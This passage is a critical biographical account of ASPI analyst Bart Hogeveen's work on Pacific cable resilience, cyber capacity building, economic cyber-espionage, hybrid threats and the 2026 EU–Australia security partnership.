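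After an earlier blackout in 2019, Tonga's government signed a 15-year contract with the satellite operator Kacific, both as a backup and to connect schools, clinics and police stations on more than 80 remote islands. The service never started because the two sides were in arbitration over an unpaid US$5.8 million.

By then Tongans depended on the international cable, which had opened only in 2013. Four out of five households received money from relatives working overseas, which the internet had made easier to send, and people sold goods through social media. The pandemic had increased this dependence by stopping international travel.

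Australia, New Zealand, the United States and others were helping Pacific governments to move services online. Each service that moved online could then be cut off by a cable break, and Tonga's cable had now broken twice in three years. Hogeveen therefore wanted digital aid to include ways of coping with both short and long outages. He also wanted donors to consider funding both repairs to weak points in the cable network and the region's own capacity to maintain it.

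Because foreign technicians could not travel to the islands during the pandemic, Hogeveen thought donors should prefer systems that local staff could run and pay for. Although he worked mainly on cyber policy at a defence-funded think tank, he also thought political attention leaned too far towards security. He considered cybercrime and incident response important, but believed rural access, good coverage and locally relevant services might do more for development.

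Later events have mostly supported him on cables. Vava'u and Ha'apai lost their connection again in 2024, which started a public debate about licensing Starlink, the satellite internet service. He had mentioned that Tuvalu was still waiting for its first cable. A World Bank project to connect it dates from 2018, but policy delays and three years of closed borders held it up, and the Carnegie Endowment reported that it was due to be finished by 2027.

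PRIF has since proposed a more specific version of his idea. When Tonga's cable breaks, two Tongan offices may be unable to reach each other online, even though the lines between them are intact. This can happen if their traffic passes through another country, or if the directory that turns web addresses into numerical ones is overseas. PRIF would put directory servers and a local internet exchange in a small prefabricated building, so that a country's internal communications could continue while its international link was down. As of April 2026, four years after Hogeveen's article, this was still a proposal.

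### The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise

Hogeveen was also involved in coordinating the donors. He served on the Advisory Board of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), according to his Development Asia profile. The forum has more than 170 members and partners, including governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. It coordinates cyber capacity-building projects and shares knowledge, partly through the Cybil Portal. When a government describes the help it needs, the forum also looks for a member able to provide it.

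In February 2020 the GFCE held its first Pacific regional meeting, in Melbourne. The Internet Society's *The GFCE meets the Pacific* lists the main themes as coordination, commitment and "contextualization", or fitting projects to local conditions. The GFCE found that some kinds of training and support were missing, and that Pacific governments, donors and the organisations running projects did not share enough information. It commissioned Cherie Lagakali, a Fijian specialist, to study whether a permanent Pacific hub could help.

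The GFCE says Hogeveen was involved in conceiving the hub and later gave its core team ad hoc advice, but it does not specify which ideas were his. His employer, ASPI, ran donor-funded projects of the kind the hub would coordinate. He therefore knew the problem first-hand, but ASPI also had a stake in the solution.

The project to set up the hub began in October 2022. The hub launched in Fiji a year later, and Kamikamica (2023) welcomed the launch in *Remarks by the Deputy PM and Minister for Trade*. Siosaia Vaipuna became its director and was to be based in Tonga, and Lagakali became senior adviser. The hub offers Pacific governments practical advice, connects them with experts from the forum's global network and tries to match donors' programs to what the countries ask for. Its team has visited Tonga to meet the government.

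It is unclear how much the hub has improved coordination. The project's entry in Cybil Portal lists two activities, both regional meetings, and one of them is the 2020 meeting, which took place before the project started. The other, in Nadi in 2023, brought a "new, coordinated approach" to cyber capacity building in the Pacific, according to the entry. The entry does not record whether donors have since dropped overlapping projects or filled gaps that Pacific governments identified, which would be a fair test of coordination. The project's listed end date of June 2025 refers to setting up the hub and does not mean that the hub has closed.

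## Deputy director and Director Europe, 2022–2026

After the norms guide came out in March 2022, Hogeveen wrote less about training officials and more about hostile acts by states. He became a deputy director of his program and then ASPI's representative in Europe, where he argued that European and Indo-Pacific governments should work together against hybrid threats.

### New posts and a renamed program

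Hogeveen was Deputy Director of ASPI's Cyber, Technology and Security program by February 2025, when he used the title in a report on economic espionage. In April 2025 the Lennart Meri Conference, a security conference in Estonia, listed him as Deputy Director (Policy) and ASPI's Resident Representative in Europe. Its profile credits him with originating ASPI's work on putting international cyber rules and norms into practice. By March 2026 he was Senior Fellow and Director Europe. He may have given up the deputy directorship by then, or his author note may have given only the newer title.

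The program was the ICPC under a new name. Cave and Wallis still used the old name in *Preparing for New Challenges* in late 2021, and ASPI's *2023-24 Annual Report* (2024) uses the new one, so the name changed between the two. Open Forum still described Hogeveen as an analyst in the International Cyber Policy Centre when it reprinted one of his articles in September 2025.

The new name fits the program's wider scope, which ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) describes as cyber policy, critical technologies, foreign interference and disinformation. The program's best-known product is a website that compares countries' research performance in 64 technologies, from quantum computing to biotechnology. The report's description of the program does not mention capacity building, Hogeveen's original job, although ASPI says elsewhere in it that its grants pay for training in the Indo-Pacific.

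ASPI's operation in Europe was smaller than the title Director Europe may suggest. In mid-2025 the institute had offices only in Canberra and Washington. Three of its 66 staff worked elsewhere overseas, up from one a year earlier.

### Economic cyber-espionage

Economic cyber-espionage is the theft of valuable business information by a foreign state or with its approval. For example, an intelligence agency might copy a drug company's research and pass it to a competitor at home. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise* includes campaigns that a government merely condones.

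In 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of major advanced and emerging economies, agreed that "no country should conduct or support ICT-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge has a large loophole because it depends on the thief's intent. Governments routinely spy on one another's weapons programs, and a stolen engine design can help both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer, so a state caught stealing one can say it wanted the design for defence.

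ASPI tested the pledge against public records of attacks on commercial targets. Its first report, *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, concluded that such espionage was rising. In a briefing note for a G20 summit, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations' prosperity*, ASPI added that more of the targeted companies and universities were in emerging economies. According to an article in The Strategist about the research, operations against private firms had quadrupled since 2015.

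That figure probably shows the right direction of change, but its size is less certain. Public records contain only the thefts that somebody discovered and disclosed, and many victims never find out. Security companies have also become better at detecting intrusions and governments more willing to announce them, which would raise the count even if the number of thefts had not changed.

In a second report with the same title, Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025) asked whether emerging economies were ready for the threat. They worked with local contributors, including a researcher at Mexico's national university, a lawyer and a cyber intelligence consultant for a telecommunications company. The project covered eleven economies in the Indo-Pacific and Latin America. In its *Country Profiles*, ASPI rated each as highly vulnerable, moderately vulnerable or needing only to stay alert. It rated Brazil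 highly vulnerable and Argentina moderately vulnerable.

The ratings measure preparedness, so they don't show that Brazil loses more secrets than Argentina. To be prepared, a country needs laws that protect the owners of intellectual property and good enough security in the industries that depend on it. In reality, according to The Strategist's article, emerging economies had become more attractive targets while their defences lagged.

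ASPI turned the research into case studies and learning materials, and in *Insights* called the project the world's first capacity-building initiative on this threat. The project thus applied the approach of the UN norms program, training governments to act on what states had already agreed, to a new subject.

### Lessons from Europe on hybrid threats

Hogeveen made his main case for learning from Europe in *Indo-Pacific should study Europe's counter-hybrid playbook*, which The Strategist published on 26 September 2025, less than three weeks after a group of Russian drones entered Poland. He counted at least 25 Russian drones and crewed aircraft that had violated the airspace of five European countries since 2022. He wrote that NATO could have dealt with the latest intruders easily, but that allies faced a harder political problem in stopping such incidents from becoming routine.

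He saw a similar problem in Asia. Taiwan faced near-weekly cyber intrusions from China, along with economic coercion, disinformation and military intimidation. The Philippines faced cyberattacks and harassment at sea.

Hogeveen recommended that Indo-Pacific governments copy three European habits:

- **Public condemnation.** After the Polish incident, every NATO and EU leader condemned it. Even Hungary and Slovakia, whose leaders are often friendly to Vladimir Putin, called it unacceptable.
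- **Fast consultation.** Poland and Estonia requested talks under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which allows a member to raise an imminent security concern with its allies. EU governments agreed on a joint position through their own committee.
- **Practical support.** NATO sent more aircraft, air defences and a frigate to its eastern border. The European Commission sped up funding for defences against drones in the Baltic and introduced another package of sanctions.

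He concluded that this playbook, although imperfect, had "delivered deterrence". His own evidence supports that only weakly. He described Russian provocations as turning from isolated incidents into a pattern, especially since August 2025. Europe may have deterred something worse, such as an open attack on a NATO member, but NATO's promise of mutual defence could equally explain why no such attack occurred. It was also too early to know whether the September measures had worked.

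It is also doubtful how much of the playbook would work in the Indo-Pacific. Hogeveen thought the region could get similar results from a "trusted, permanent framework" without new legal structures or a defence pact. But the European responses relied on such structures. NATO had a treaty procedure for calling the meeting and forces to send afterwards, and the EU had a budget and sanctions law. Southeast Asia has nothing comparable. Sharing information and helping a country repair its networks would be easier to copy than joint condemnation.

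Cave and Wallis, both at ASPI, had already called for an Indo-Pacific hybrid threats centre in 2021, and Lesley Seebeck made a similar case on Open Forum in June 2022. IAI, an Italian think tank, has suggested a centre of excellence under NATO, the EU or both. Hogeveen's version was looser than a formal centre, which governments might find easier to join but also easier to ignore.

### When the United States withdrew

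On 7 January 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations. One was the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, on whose advisory board Hogeveen had served. Another was the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), which the United States had helped to found. Its director called the decision regrettable.

Hogeveen responded less than two weeks later in *America walks away*. He thought the order was more symbolic than immediately disruptive. The United States was only a minor donor to Hybrid CoE, for example, so its departure would not close the centre. He worried more that if the withdrawals continued, partners would lose American expertise and intelligence and find it harder to agree on who was behind an attack. China and Russia might then test how far they could go.

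He wanted Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea to take on more of the work with the EU, including training and developing norms. He also hoped this would encourage the United States to re-engage, since Washington had long complained that its partners did too little. The opposite seems about as likely, because an administration that wants to save money and staff has less reason to return if its partners can run these bodies without American contributions of either.

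The administration argued that the organisations duplicated one another, were inefficient and did not match US priorities. *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepts that a government may legitimately reassess such commitments but calls for something to replace them. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* is more critical and notes that the administration still described cybersecurity as a priority.

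Hogeveen did not address the complaint about duplication, although two months later he made a similar criticism of EU institutions and member states for running overlapping programs on cyber, counterterrorism and critical infrastructure. But an American departure doesn't remove any overlap, because the organisations carry on without the United States.

### The EU–Australia partnership

Australia and the EU signed a Security and Defence Partnership in March 2026, after negotiations that began in earnest the previous November. Hogeveen had applauded Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's decision to pursue it in July 2025, before writing his ASPI explainer, *The EU-Australia security and defence agreement*.

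The partnership is not legally binding. It records what the EU, its 27 member states and Australia want to work on, but does not oblige any of them to defend another. It was the EU's eleventh such partnership in two years and its fourth in the Indo-Pacific, after those with Japan, South Korea and India. Hogeveen lists 17 topics, including support for Ukraine, maritime security, disinformation and climate.

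Some cooperation already had a firmer basis. A 2010 agreement lets the EU and Australia exchange classified information, and a 2015 arrangement lets Australian experts and troops join EU crisis missions. Australian police have been at Europol, the EU's police organisation, since 2007. The new partnership brings these fields together and adds others, such as defence procurement, hybrid threats and critical technologies.

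#### Access to the defence fund

The largest potential gain for Australian companies is in Security Action for Europe (SAFE), through which the EU finances joint arms purchases by its member states. The current round is worth €150 billion. To take part, Australia would need another agreement with the EU beyond the partnership it has signed, and would pay a fee that Hogeveen expects to be minimal. Companies whose products meet EU and NATO standards could then compete for contracts on better terms.

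Hogeveen was writing about the next round, and he did not estimate its size or how much Australian companies might sell. The €150 billion is the amount European governments can currently borrow or spend through the scheme, so it gives little indication of what Australia would earn. Most of the likely competitors for that money are European.

He also recommended that Australia join Horizon Europe, the EU's €93.5 billion research program for 2021–2027. Joining would require an agreement separate from the partnership and an Australian contribution. He thought the cost was justified because technology partnerships and the movement of skilled people had become less secure.

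#### Why earlier efforts stalled

According to Hogeveen, previous EU–Australia initiatives stalled because the two sides had limited capacity to deliver, lacked tangible projects and prioritised other partners. He did not name the initiatives, so it is hard to judge which reason mattered most. The official visits he cites suggest that the European side did not make Australia a priority. The EU's foreign policy chief had last visited Australia in 2018, and Ursula von der Leyen's trip in March 2026 was the first by a Commission president in 14 years.

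Much of the early work under the partnership will be talks between officials, with an annual dialogue to check progress. Hogeveen considered this useful but insufficient. He wanted ministerial involvement, more visits in both directions, and larger roles for the EU ambassador in Canberra and Australia's mission in Brussels. He also wanted the EU to coordinate better, because Australia's smaller bureaucracy struggles to deal with so many separate European programs.

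Above all, he wanted visible projects. One was a joint platform to help countries in the Indo-Pacific recognise and prepare for hybrid threats. It would draw on Europe's experience of Russia and Australia's experience of foreign interference. Australia could also share its knowledge of China's behaviour in the South China Sea and around Taiwan. In return, closer coordination with the EU could help Australia resist economic pressure. Around the time Australia was itself a target, the EU designed its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to answer such pressure with economic countermeasures.

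#### The American question

Hogeveen presented the partnership as cooperation between liberal democracies with common interests, and insisted that it was not a response to doubts about the United States. He called the US alliance Australia's "single most foundational and essential partnership".

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his work that year. In January he had urged Australia and others to work more closely with the EU because the United States was stepping back. The explainer itself describes the partnership as part of a trend of US allies forming new partnerships. Shared values may well explain why Australia chose the EU, but not the timing, since they existed long before 2025. Hogeveen's stronger argument is that the partnership cannot replace the alliance, because it contains no promise of military help.

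### Opposing views and later developments

An account of EU–Australia relations in the Indo-Pacific published by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, is more pessimistic. It describes the two as acting in parallel at best, and at worst ignoring or competing with each other, despite their leaders' commitments. This lack of coordination lets Pacific states play donors off against one another and gives China more influence than its involvement justifies.

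If that is right, more staff and more visits won't be enough. Australia and the EU would have to plan aid together, and each would sometimes have to give up a project that the other could do better. The partnership does include coordinating capacity building in the Pacific and Southeast Asia. Hogeveen lists this among its topics but does not develop it, which is surprising because he had spent so much of his career on capacity building.

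Australia continued to build its European ties after the signing. In June 2026, its foreign and defence ministers held talks with Britain, Germany, France and Finland, according to The Strategist's *Australia and Europe at the centre of coalition against hybrid threats*. Australia and Germany announced negotiations on an agreement to make joint military exercises easier. Britain and Australia named two Russian threat actors and attributed growing cyber activity to Chinese security companies. Australia took these steps with individual governments, one of them outside the EU, so they are weak evidence that the partnership itself was working.

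Hogeveen's proposed platform has advanced a little further. The EU engaged ASPI to study whether a framework on hybrid threats for both regions was feasible, according to The Strategist's *EU and Australia in pole-position to lead an inter-regional hybrid-threats framework*. ASPI's initial review found 40 security initiatives in the Indo-Pacific, most of them limited to one area, subject or function, such as sharing intelligence. The article therefore proposed a small platform to connect governments and give them access to technical help, starting with cyber threats, foreign information manipulation and critical infrastructure.

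The 40 initiatives could also be a reason not to add another. Small governments already have trouble staffing the meetings they attend, and a platform that only added more meetings would make this worse. It would need to take over some of the coordination that officials now do separately.

ASPI also has an interest in concluding that the framework is needed, because it could later bring ASPI more work and the study's funder already supports the idea. In his January article, Hogeveen praised HIPPA, an EU-backed project that examines the prospects for such a mechanism. This is probably the same study, but he did not mention ASPI's role. The proposal may still be right, but an assessment by someone without a stake in it would be more convincing.

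As for SAFE, neither of The Strategist's mid-2026 articles mentions the further agreement that Australian companies would need.

### Statements on AI

Hogeveen has said little about AI in his known publications. In his explainer, he lists military AI and international AI governance among the partnership's topics but gives no view of his own on either. He states in his author note that "AI contributed no ideas to this report". Cyber Daily reported that ASPI has since started a separate research program on AI and security, led by David Wroe.
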